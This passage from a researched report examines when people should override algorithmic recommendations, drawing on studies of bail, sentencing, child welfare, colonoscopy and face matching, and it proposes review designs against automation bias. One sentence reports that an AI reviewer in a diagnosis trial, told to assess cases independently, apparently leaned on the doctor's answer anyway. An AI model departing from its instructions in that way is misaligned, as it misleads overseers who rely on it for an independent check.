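| Judge, following the tool's recommendation | 900 | 90 |
| Judge, overriding it | 100 | 30 |
| Judge, in total | 1,000 | 120 (12%) |
| Tool, if the judge had always followed it | 1,000 | 105 (10.5%) |

The swap therefore added 15 failures, or 1.5 percentage points. In practice, few judges release everyone, so researchers have to extrapolate. If judges who release 80% of this group see 9.5% of them miss court, and judges who release 90% see 10%, a straight line through those points reaches 10.5% at 100%. The estimate is reliable only if the trend stays close to that line up to 100% and the data cover many judges.

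The comparison also has to hold the release rate fixed. If a judge follows the tool's ranking exactly but releases 1,100 people instead of 1,000, more people will fail to return to court. The judge has accepted more risk in order to release more people, but is no worse at predicting who will return.

Governments occasionally reveal the missing outcomes by taking the decision away from judges. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences. The programme cut the hours they spent in detention by 43% and raised missed court appearances by 3.3 percentage points. New arrests rose by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance.

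### Sixty-two bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied overrides using 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool adds up points for factors such as age, past arrests and pending charges. It scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of being arrested again. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 on the risk of a new arrest, which is about 16% of cases.

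Judges could override the tool for any reason. They released 54% of the people it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. The court ran day and night with judges on rotating shifts, so the researchers compared judges who worked the same kinds of shift.

For each of a series of score cutoffs, they plotted the judges' release rates against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, which they call *misconduct*. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100%, as in the example above. This let them estimate misconduct under the algorithm at every release rate the judges had chosen. They compared each judge's actual results with these estimates.

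On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by picking people at random. They also estimate that, at the same release rate, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They report the same split in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

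The comparison with random choice is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share of judges who did worse than chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. The 90% figure for the comparison with the algorithm has a standard error of 6 points and held up in most of the researchers' checks. It was 87% or more when they relied less on extrapolation, and 91% when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Judges' results in the first half of their cases also predicted their results in the second half, which luck alone would not explain.

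This result depended mostly on random assignment. When the researchers ignored it and filled in the missing outcomes with the best and worst possible values, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

They also calculate that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%, though the number of incidents would have risen. Out of every 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, of whom 132 missed court or were arrested again. If all 1,000 had been released, 147 would have done so. The 170 people kept in jail would therefore have added only 15, a rate of 9%, making them less risky than the people the judges released. That 9% is very rough, since an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change it by about six points.

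The judges in this study had little chance to learn anything that wasn't already available to the tool. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes and took place by video. They rarely asked defendants questions, unlike the judge who asked the burglary defendant about his missed hearings.

### What the better judges did differently

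The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on the tool's own factors, so their success did not come from deferring more. Years of experience, sex, race, party and a law degree did not predict who did well. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but the researchers tested eight characteristics and this result was borderline, so a court would be unwise to choose judges by it.

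The better judges seem to differ from the weaker ones in how they used information that the tool left out. To test this, the researchers built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the tool's factors alone. The better judges did better than the model of their own decisions, so whatever else they considered was helping them. The weaker judges did worse than their model and would have improved by deciding as it predicted.

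Weaker judges were less willing than better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult, a charge that did predict it. In a survey, they put far more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, drug use and money.

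Weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After they heard the case of someone arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

This comparison calls for caution for two reasons. First, the researchers counted a judge as "high-skill" unless they were at least 90% sure that the judge did worse than the algorithm, so the group probably includes some who did. As a group, though, the high-skill judges released defendants whose misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the rate for the other judges was 3.5 points above it. Second, the high-skill judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. If those conditions helped people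 stay out of trouble, some of the judges' apparent skill at prediction was skill at choosing release conditions.

### The judge, the tool or both

In the Dane County trial, by contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the risk assessment tool alone would generally have made worse decisions about cash bail than the judge. They also found that the tool did not make the judge's decisions more accurate.

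The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Angelova and colleagues fixed the release rate and asked who ranked defendants better. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted wrong decisions, including cash bail for people who would have come back without it. A tool that ranks people well can still do badly on the second measure if it recommends bail too often. The trial's early data fit this explanation, since Imai and colleagues concluded that the recommendations might be too severe unless a county gave heavy weight to avoiding missed hearings and new crimes. The tools also differed, as the mid-Atlantic city had developed its own and updated it for local defendants, while Dane County used the Public Safety Assessment, which many counties share.

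In the same preliminary data, the assessment seemed to make the judge more lenient towards women regardless of their risk and stricter towards men with high scores. It widened the existing difference between the sexes but had no substantial effect on racial differences.

*Triage Score* (2026), which reports a newer trial of the same tool in Utah, deals with selective labels differently. It adjusts for all the information judges had when they decided, including the sworn statements in which police explain an arrest. A released defendant can then stand in for a detained one who looked the same on everything the judge knew. The method works only if the researchers missed nothing that influenced the judge.

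Experimenters outside the courts can avoid missing outcomes by setting tasks whose answers they know. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 such experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. It also did worse at making decisions than at creating content. In an earlier review by Hemmer and colleagues, assisted people did best in only 16 of the 53 articles that tested people, algorithms and the two together.

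A good tool is hard to improve on by overriding it. Suppose a tool answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Its user overrides 60 of the 100 wrong answers but also 90 of the 900 right ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. To raise accuracy, the user would have to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. If the tool were right only 60% of the time, the threshold would be one and a half times.

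Evidence from ordinary work is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which managers who often overrode a hiring test hired worse employees, and another in which many doctors' departures from heart treatment guidelines were no better than random. But they also cite evidence that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

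### Screeners who caught bad scores

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate, using a tool that gives each call a risk score. For a time, a technical fault corrupted some of the scores. In a 2020 study, De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault to test whether workers could tell. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the study, workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

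This is good evidence that experienced staff can direct their overrides at mistakes. Besides the score, the workers had the caller's account and could look up the family's records. But the evidence doesn't establish that they caught enough wrong scores to make up for the right ones they rejected. Lee and colleagues cite a less encouraging experiment by Sele and Chugunova, in which people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

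Operators may also use a score mainly to decide whom to look at, and then apply their own knowledge. At Georgia State University, an algorithm flagged students who might need help, and advisers decided whom to contact. Lee and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which an estimated two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context the algorithm lacked.

### Overrides that narrow or widen racial gaps

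In Allegheny County, overrides also reduced a racial disparity. In 2022, Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with what the tool alone would have done. The tool would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward for investigation, while the workers' decisions produced a gap of 9 points.

Workers could have narrowed the gap by sparing Black families needless investigations, by ignoring real danger to Black children, or by investigating more white families. To choose between these explanations, an assessor needs to know what happened to the children afterwards, so the problem of missing outcomes applies here too.

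In Kentucky, overrides helped widen the racial gap that followed the 2011 law. Judges could already see whether each defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk. The law made no money bail the default recommendation for the low and moderate groups, about 90% of cases. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the median judge overrode this default about two-thirds of the time. Releases rose by 4 percentage points, but full compliance could have raised them by 37.

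Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that the recommendation raised the share of white defendants who got no money bail by 17.5 percentage points and the share of Black defendants by 9.4. If judges had always followed it, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points. It had been between 1 and 2 points before the law, so the tool would have widened it even without overrides, but the overrides widened it much more.

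Most of this came from differences between judges rather than from individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently. When Albright compared defendants who had the same judge, the racial difference in the law's effect shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with more Black defendants in their courts changed their practice less for everyone. Albright suggests that these judges may have felt less protected from political criticism, but they could also have differed in experience or in the crime rates they faced. Training each judge to treat defendants alike would therefore do little to close the gap. Albright left the racial comparison out of the introduction and conclusion of the 2025 version, which focuses on the recommendation's overall effect.

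The mid-Atlantic study suggests that accuracy and racial fairness can improve together. Among defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be arrested again, about a third of the judges produced smaller disparities between white and non-white defendants than the algorithm did. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy were also more likely to beat it on fairness.

### Mercy for the young

So far an override has counted as a mistake if more people then missed court or committed crimes. Judges in Virginia seem to have had another goal as well. In the early 2000s the state began giving them risk scores when they sentenced people for nonviolent felonies, and recommended keeping those with low scores out of jail and prison.

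In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that the scores affected sentencing. They compared people just below the cutoff, who were recommended for a sentence without jail, with almost identical people just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges kept fewer than half of the people with that recommendation out of jail, and they seemed to use the scores less over time. The researchers found no change in the overall incarceration rate and no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

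Age explains part of this. It is one of the strongest predictors of crime, so young defendants get high scores. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider young people less to blame. The table shows how the tool affected defendants under 23 relative to older ones, and what a simulation suggests would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation.

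| Change for defendants under 23, relative to older ones | With judges' overrides | With full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being locked up | up 4 percentage points | up 15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | up 12% | up 53% |

An assessor who scored these judges only on reoffending would conclude that they were bad at spotting dangerous people. Stevenson and Doleac think some earlier studies made this mistake and so exaggerated how much crime algorithms could prevent.

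Leniency toward young defendants explains only some of the overrides, though, because judges also jailed many people with low scores. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences. Discretion therefore helped young defendants but left some others worse off. Racial disparities also grew in the courts where the scores had most influence, partly because judges were more lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high score.

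Judges may also override the tool to protect their own careers. Many of the judges whom Stevenson and Doleac interviewed said that releasing someone who then offends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who wouldn't have. Some evidence from Kentucky suggests that this affects decisions. The risk predictions there did not change in 2011, but judges became more lenient once the legislature recommended leniency and could share the blame. The later version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates that leniency increased by 30–40% for defendants close to the cutoff, after allowing for judges who had not looked at the risk levels before. Protecting a judge's career is an aim that the tool doesn't measure, but no court would accept it as a reason to detain someone.

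### The neediest or those who would gain most

In social services, the legitimate aims of helping the neediest and securing the most stable homes can conflict in a single case. Suppose one place in supported housing is free. Household A has a 10% chance of finding a stable home without it and a 30% chance with it. Household B has a 40% chance without it and an 80% chance with it. A rule that puts the neediest first gives the place to A. A caseworker who overrides the rule in favour of B raises the expected number of stable homes, because B gains 40 percentage points and A would gain 20. Whether the override counts as an error depends on which aim the assessor adopts.

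*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this choice and compares the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. In the model, caseworkers can't override every recommendation they disagree with, because housing is scarce and managers notice overrides. Each override uses up part of a limited budget, so a caseworker has to decide whether to override now or save the budget for a later case.

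Suppose a caseworker has one override to use over two days. On each day, there is an even chance that the less needy household would benefit more, and when it would, the average gain is 10 points. An override saved for tomorrow is therefore worth 5 points on average. The caseworker should use it today only if the gain is greater than 5, and should otherwise follow the recommendation even when it seems wrong. Pokharel and colleagues prove that the best rate of overriding depends on how unevenly the gains are spread, not on how large they are in general. If a few cases offer enormous gains, as when a place averts an immediate danger, it is worth waiting for them.

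In St. Louis, caseworkers directed more of their overrides to a type of housing when places in it had just opened up. They also overrode the rule more often on Mondays and early in the financial year, although staffing could explain that. An assessor who saw fewer overrides on Fridays might wrongly infer that caseworkers agreed with the rule more by the end of the week.

The study can't establish whether these departures helped. No algorithm made recommendations in the records, so the researchers inferred a standard rule from caseworkers' usual decisions and counted exceptions to it as overrides. They did not measure whether the households that benefited from the exceptions did better than those that lost out.

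### How to tell an error from another aim

Angelova and colleagues chose to study bail partly to avoid this dispute. The law in the city they studied allowed judges to consider only the risk of missed hearings and new arrests, so a judge who released a riskier person out of sympathy was failing at the assigned task. The researchers acknowledge that decisions in sentencing and university admissions are harder to evaluate, because officials there may pursue several aims at once.

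Judges may pursue other aims even where the law forbids it. Stevenson and Doleac expect that reluctance to jail teenagers also affects bail decisions. The mid-Atlantic data allow a partial test. If judges seemed to do worse than the algorithm only because they favoured the young, they should have matched it when choosing among people of similar age. But at least 74% did worse than the algorithm within every group the researchers examined by age, race, education and seriousness of the charge. A general preference for one of those groups is therefore an unlikely explanation. The test can't rule out sympathy for circumstances the data didn't record, such as being the only carer for a small child.

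The reaction to other people's crimes is stronger evidence of error. No aim a court would recognize, including mercy, justifies detaining someone because another person committed a murder last week. Assessors can look for similar signs in their own records, such as decisions that change with the previous case or a news story.

Where an aim is legitimate, the assessor can estimate how many extra failures result from it. Suppose the judge who swapped 100 defendants for another 100 and added 15 failures wanted to release half of the 200 defendants under 23 whom the tool recommended detaining. Of the 100 released, 30 missed court, compared with 15 if the judge had followed the tool. Outcomes from other judges suggest that only 22 would have missed court if this judge had picked the 100 young defendants with the lowest scores. Seven of the 15 extra failures then result from leniency towards the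 young, and the other eight from the choice of which young people to release. If the judge had chosen those with children to look after, some of the eight might result from that aim too, but the assessor could find out only if the court had recorded who had children.

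## Design the review so that people can catch errors

The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study mostly did worse than their tool, but they had very little time and rarely questioned defendants. Their poor record could justify restricting overrides or giving judges more time and better information. Before choosing, a court needs to know why its judges follow or reject the tool, because a measure aimed at the wrong cause won't help. For example, reminding judges to check the score does little if they have nothing to check it against.

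### Judge before seeing the output

People who see an answer first tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call *anchoring*. An office can guard against anchoring by hiding the system's output until the operator has recorded a judgement. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this on student teachers at a Chinese university, who chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each of 12 classroom scenarios. One group of 80 chose before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise, while another 80 saw the recommendation first. Half of the recommendations contained a plausible mistake. In those cases, the odds of a final answer that matched an expert panel's were 1.9 times as high in the group that judged first.

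When the recommendation was good, the group that judged first did slightly worse, though chance could explain the difference. Even a small loss would matter, because good recommendations make up a much larger share in most offices than in this experiment. Suppose people who see the recommendation first get 80% of cases right when it is good and 50% when it is misleading. If Yan's estimates hold, judging first changes these figures to about 77% and 66%. Overall accuracy then clearly improves if half the recommendations are misleading, but falls by about 1.4 points if only one in ten is. The true loss on good recommendations may be zero, in which case judging first would help at any error rate.

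In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tried a similar remedy on a task closer to police work. In one of their experiments, 86 people compared pairs of faces with help from an algorithm that was right 92.5% of the time. They saw the algorithm's answer alongside some pairs, but for others they decided first and saw its answer only if it differed from their own. The table converts the published percentages into mistakes per 1,000 pairs.

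| Type of mistake | Verdict shown with the faces | Own decision first, verdict shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct verdict | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted a wrong verdict | 21 | 9 |
| Made the same mistake as the algorithm before seeing its verdict | – | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

The difference in total mistakes was not statistically significant. But people who had judged first were fairly good at telling useful corrections from harmful ones. The percentages imply that they accepted about 59% of the correct ones and 16% of the wrong ones. The weakness of the method was the 19 shared mistakes, which nobody reviewed because the operator and the system agreed. An office could reduce these by also asking for a second look at some pairs on which they agree, especially those with scores near the threshold.

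In another of the experiments, 80 participants could choose when to see the verdict, and they asked for it on 27% of pairs. They asked when they were unsure and then tended to follow it, so overall accuracy was about the same as when everyone saw every verdict.

The office can also use a formula to combine the operator's recorded first judgement with the system's score, instead of asking the operator to weigh the two. Kokje and colleagues cite research by Phillips and colleagues in which combining one trained face examiner's judgements with an algorithm's produced perfect accuracy on the test. Ordinary officers would probably not do as well, but the method avoids anchoring altogether.

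### Allow enough time for each case

Officers in the London trials sometimes had only seconds to compare two faces. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, more time improved accuracy modestly. With help from the system, participants were right about 77.6% of pairs seen for two seconds and 79.8% of those seen for ten. Their own answers improved a little more, from about 63% to 68%. Wrong verdicts from the system cut accuracy by 44% at two seconds and 31% at ten, but the experiment included too few of them to rule out chance.

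The pictures disappeared before participants saw the verdict, so they couldn't use any extra time to check it against the faces. A police force that gives its officers ten more seconds should keep both pictures on the screen. It also has to accept that some people will walk away in the meantime.

In an office, time per case depends mostly on the caseload. A caseworker who has six hours a day for reviews and needs 12 minutes for each can handle 30 cases. If a manager assigns 60, the caseworker has to skim files or leave some unread, whatever the procedure requires. An automated tool may not free up as much time for the extra cases as managers expect. In Skitka's flight simulation, participants with the automated aid rated the task just as difficult as those without it did, and were no better at keeping the aircraft on target.

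A caseload limit costs money or creates a backlog, which can keep someone in jail longer while they wait for a bail decision. Software that blocks the "accept" button for a minimum time is cheaper, but an operator who decided in five seconds may simply wait until the button works. A minimum review time is more useful for planning shifts, because managers can use it to work out how many cases a team can properly review.

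### Rotate staff and plant test cases

When wrong outputs are rare, people get used to accepting them. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, participants compared 160 pairs of faces, only a tenth of which showed different people. The computer gave some of them only a verdict, "match" or "mismatch". Within the first 40 pairs they had become more willing to call two faces the same, and they stayed that way.

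Rotation helps with tiredness, and Hua and colleagues cite research in which people became worse at comparing faces the longer they worked. It does less to counter the habit of accepting matches, because an officer who returns from a break faces the same long run of them. It also requires more trained staff, and handing over mid-alert could cause new mistakes.

A planted test case is an example with a known answer that a supervisor slips into the ordinary queue. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Suppose an office reviews 200 recommendations a day and two are wrong. Planting 20 more wrong recommendations raises the share of errors from 1% to 10% and adds a tenth to the workload. But in face matching, people still miss far more mismatches when 10% of the pairs are mismatched than when 50% are. To reach 50%, the office would have to plant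 196 wrong recommendations a day, which would nearly double the work.

Tests can make reviewers so suspicious that they reject more correct outputs. Reviewers may also mistake a real case for a test. For police alerts, where wrong matches are often common and correct ones rare, a true match is the more useful test. South Wales Police already had a list of staff who could walk past the cameras for this purpose. A test that uses anyone else must end in the control room, before the street team goes after a stranger.

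### Ask for reasons either way

Operators can also follow a system because it protects them from blame. If a caseworker can accept a recommendation with one click but has to fill in a form to override it, only the override leaves an explanation that others can criticize. If the form takes five minutes, a caseworker who overrides 8 of 40 recommendations a day also spends 40 minutes on forms. Requiring a one-line reason for every decision instead, at half a minute each, would take 20 minutes a day, and caseworkers would explain agreeing and disagreeing in the same way.

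Making overrides difficult can lead operators to use their discretion in less visible ways. Lee and colleagues cite fieldwork by Brayne and Christin, who found that algorithmic tools in a police department and a criminal court tended to move discretion to less visible parts of the organization. For instance, a caseworker who can't easily override a score might change an answer on the intake form to get a different score.

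Written reasons leave a record, but they may not improve the decision. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) asked participants to justify a random selection of their judgements. In two experiments, this left accuracy unchanged and made participants less confident. That could increase deference, because people who doubt their own answer are more likely to switch. Hua's participants changed to the system's verdict on about 30% of the pairs where they had been guessing and 7% of those where they had felt certain. Both rates were similar whether the verdict was right or wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making (2026)* also reports that less confident people were more likely to switch, among 27 people whose first answers differed from an AI's. None of these experiments tested whether asking for reasons makes people switch, but an office can avoid the risk by asking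 only after the final decision.

Experiments on accountability have had different results, partly because they made people answerable for different things. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that people made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In the combat simulation described in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students made more mistakes with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80%, but the difference disappeared when they were held accountable.

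In an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may just have been more careful people. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that reminding participants in a hiring experiment that they were responsible for the decision didn't help either. In *When Thinking Pays Off (2025)*, however, changing people's incentives reduced over-reliance on the AI and improved their results with it. A reminder therefore seems to be a weaker form of accountability than consequences that depend on getting the answer right.

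Those consequences are hard to apply fairly to police officers, because when they dismiss a correct alert, the mistake is rarely discovered. An officer held accountable only for known mistakes would do best to dismiss every doubtful alert. Test cases can correct this, because the supervisor knows the right answer whichever way the officer decides.

### Show where the system is weak

An operator can't adjust to a system's weak spots without knowing where they are. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations, which many researchers had hoped would help, made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The same year, Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance with designs that made people think before accepting a recommendation, such as showing the AI's explanation only on request. Participants liked these designs least, which is a problem if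 operators can find a way around them.

Newer studies have not shown that explanations generally help. Kokje and colleagues describe studies in which explanations improved decisions, made no difference or increased over-reliance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea (2026)* cites evidence that over-reliance is stronger with harder tasks and more elaborate explanations. Simpler information has done better in some settings, and *First Impressions (2026)* cites a study in which confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model's house-price estimates. It also cites a study in which combining explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance in predicting diabetes. In the hiring experiment that BrainFacts describes, ratings on several factors worked better than a single overall score.

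When people compare faces, seeing a similarity score seems to affect which mistakes they make more than how many. In the research where mismatches were rare, people who saw scores were no more accurate overall than people who saw only "match" or "mismatch". But they were less inclined to say "match", and they changed their minds less when the score was close to the threshold. People who saw only the verdict became as confident about the computer's doubtful matches as about its clear ones. At a border, their greater inclination to say "match" would let through more travellers with somebody else's passport.

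Kokje and colleagues found no benefit from adding scores to the verdict. Half of their pairs were matches, so participants were less in the habit of saying "match" and the scores had less to correct. When participants could choose to see the score, they asked for it mostly when they already doubted the verdict, and then rejected many correct verdicts. A score is probably most useful where one answer is much more common than the other and the operator has learned what a score near the threshold means.

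The way managers describe a system also affects how much people defer to it. Kokje and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people followed an algorithm more when told it was highly accurate, although its accuracy stayed the same. A briefing that calls a system "100% effective", as one London officer did, could increase deference before the first alert. A better briefing would give the share of alerts that proved correct in similar deployments and show officers typical wrong matches.

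Skitka's experiments support teaching people about specific errors. In a study of 144 students, those who had learned about errors of commission and omission made an average of 2.6 errors of commission out of a possible six, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. Neither telling participants that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" on the screen made a significant difference. None of these measures reduced errors of omission, so an operator who learns to question alerts may still overlook problems the system fails to flag.

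Accurate information about an algorithm doesn't remove people's resistance to it either. Participants in the study of rare mismatches often overruled the algorithm, even though they knew it had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests and it made no mistakes in the experiment. Their ratings of how alike two faces were agreed only moderately with the algorithm's scores, so some pairs that it correctly matched must have looked like different people to them. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that people with more trust in automation gained more from such a system. But encouraging trust would be a mistake if the system in use were less accurate than the one in the experiment.

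Sometimes the best response to a known weakness is to fix the software. BrainFacts describes a 2023 study in which AI raised clinicians' accuracy on knee scans from 87.2% to 96.4%. Automation bias accounted for almost half the remaining mistakes, and the researchers adjusted the model so it gave clinicians fewer wrong answers to follow.

### Keep practising without the system

Operators who rely on a system may become less able to work without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera while AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In procedures done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before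 the centres introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after.

The fall is too large to dismiss as chance, but AI may not have caused it. The researchers didn't assign doctors or periods at random, and the patients, the season or some other trend could have changed over the six months. They still found lower detection after adjusting for some of these differences, but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

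*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each procedure.

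The studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Doctors in Poland were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas doctors in Norway had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is also imprecise enough to allow for a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Polish result is more relevant to a hospital worried about its AI suddenly breaking down, because its doctors would have to manage without AI straight after relying on it.

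AI may even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with AI was associated with better performance later, but they followed only six doctors.

Regular work without the system is the natural remedy, but it can deprive patients of help. While using AI, the inexperienced Norwegian doctors found growths in 39.5% of procedures, about 8 more per 100 than before. If they practised without it, they could miss growths in several patients per 100. The experienced doctors gained nothing detectable from AI, so their patients would lose little from unaided practice. Operators who record a judgement before seeing the output get some practice in every case without losing the system's help.

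### Keep the second reviewer independent

Adding a second reviewer may not reduce errors. In Skitka's study of 144 students, two-person crews made as many errors of omission and commission as people working alone. Each crew member may have relied on the other to check, and the co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve.

A second opinion catches more errors when it is independent of the first. Suppose a stop requires two officers to agree, and each accepts 40% of wrong matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both accept only 16% of wrong matches. If the second officer always copies the first, the figure stays at 40%. Even officers who don't talk to each other would fall somewhere in between, because some strangers look alike to everyone. Requiring agreement also rejects some correct matches. If each officer alone accepts 80% of those, the pair may accept as few as 64%.

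It is safer to withhold the first reviewer's answer until the second has recorded one, because asking the second reviewer to ignore it isn't enough. This applies to AI reviewers too. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of diagnosis with AI, the researchers told an AI system to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's assessment, but the transcripts suggested that it relied on the doctor's answer anyway. Withholding the first answer takes twice as much staff time if both reviewers are people, and somebody must decide what happens when they disagree.

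### Send only some cases to a person

Having people review every case can make a good system's decisions less accurate. Hua's participants were right 79% of the time with help from a system that was right 92.3% of the time on its own. An office could instead let the system decide clear cases and send only doubtful ones to a person.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs of faces, 800 have scores far from the threshold and 200 have scores close to it. The system correctly judges 98% of the clear pairs and 70% of the close ones. A reviewer who sees the system's verdict correctly judges 90% of the clear pairs and 80% of the close ones.

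| Who decides | Mistakes on 800 clear pairs | Mistakes on 200 close pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 16 | 60 | 76 |
| Reviewer decides every pair | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Reviewer decides close pairs only | 16 | 40 | 56 |

Routing produces the fewest mistakes here because the reviewer is better than the system on the close pairs and worse on the clear ones. The same staff could also spend five times as long on each pair they review. The system is wrong about 30% of the close pairs but only 7.6% of all pairs, so reviewers would encounter errors more often and should be less inclined to accept everything.

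The advantage disappears if people struggle with the same pairs as the system, and research on rare mismatches suggests they often do. If the reviewer is right about only 65% of the close pairs, routing those pairs to the reviewer produces 86 mistakes, ten more than the system makes alone. An office has to measure its reviewers' accuracy on close pairs from its own cases before it chooses a review design.

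Routing also leaves the system's confident mistakes uncorrected. In the example, nobody looks at the 16 wrong decisions on clear pairs, and each could harm someone. A police force can limit the danger by routing in one direction only, so that software can discard a weak match but never order a stop. Live facial recognition already works this way, because officers see only the faces that score above the threshold.

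### One face match, redesigned

A single procedure for a watchlist alert can combine these measures. The street team stands 42 metres beyond the camera, which gives the control room about 30 seconds before a pedestrian arrives. Two officers sit at separate screens, and neither sees the other's answer until both have recorded one. A supervisor decides whether to stop the person.

| Step | What the screen shows | Who decides | What the system records |
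|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First comparison, 10 seconds | The two faces at equal size, without name, offence or score | Each officer chooses "same", "different" or "can't tell" | Both answers, confidence and time taken |
| 2. Second look, 10 seconds | Both answers, the faces, and the score beside the threshold | Each officer keeps or changes the answer | Final answers, kept separate from the first |
| 3. Decision on the stop, 5 seconds | The offence, the person's age and whether the police still want them | The supervisor, who may order a stop only if both officers answered "same" | The decision and the time |
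| 4. Message to the street, 5 seconds | Both faces, a full-length picture and any safety warning | A street officer, who may cancel the stop but may not revive a dismissed alert | Whether officers stopped the person, cancelled or lost sight of them |
| 5. Afterwards | The result of any identity check | – | The result, and one-line reasons from the supervisor and both officers |

Officers normally see a pair of photographs only when the software has found a match, so an alert reveals the software's answer. To prevent this, the control room mixes in test pairs of volunteers' photographs, and half of these pairs show the same person. With 20 test pairs and five real alerts a day, officers can infer very little from seeing a pair on the screen. The tests take each officer a few minutes a day, break up the long quiet periods and show whether someone has begun to accept or reject too many pairs.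 They end after the second step, so the street team never hears about them.

While the officers compare the faces, a colleague on the pavement keeps the person in view under orders not to approach. The London street teams sometimes treated a request to look for someone as an order to stop them, so the force uses a different radio phrase for each. The offence appears only after the officers have compared the faces, because knowing it can make a poor match harder to dismiss. If the supervisor sees that the case has closed, the officers don't stop the person, however good the match. The force has to prepare this information before the deployment, since five seconds is too little time to search another database.

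Officers change places every half hour, between alerts. At the morning briefing, they learn what share of earlier alerts proved correct. Once a month, they compare faces without the software.

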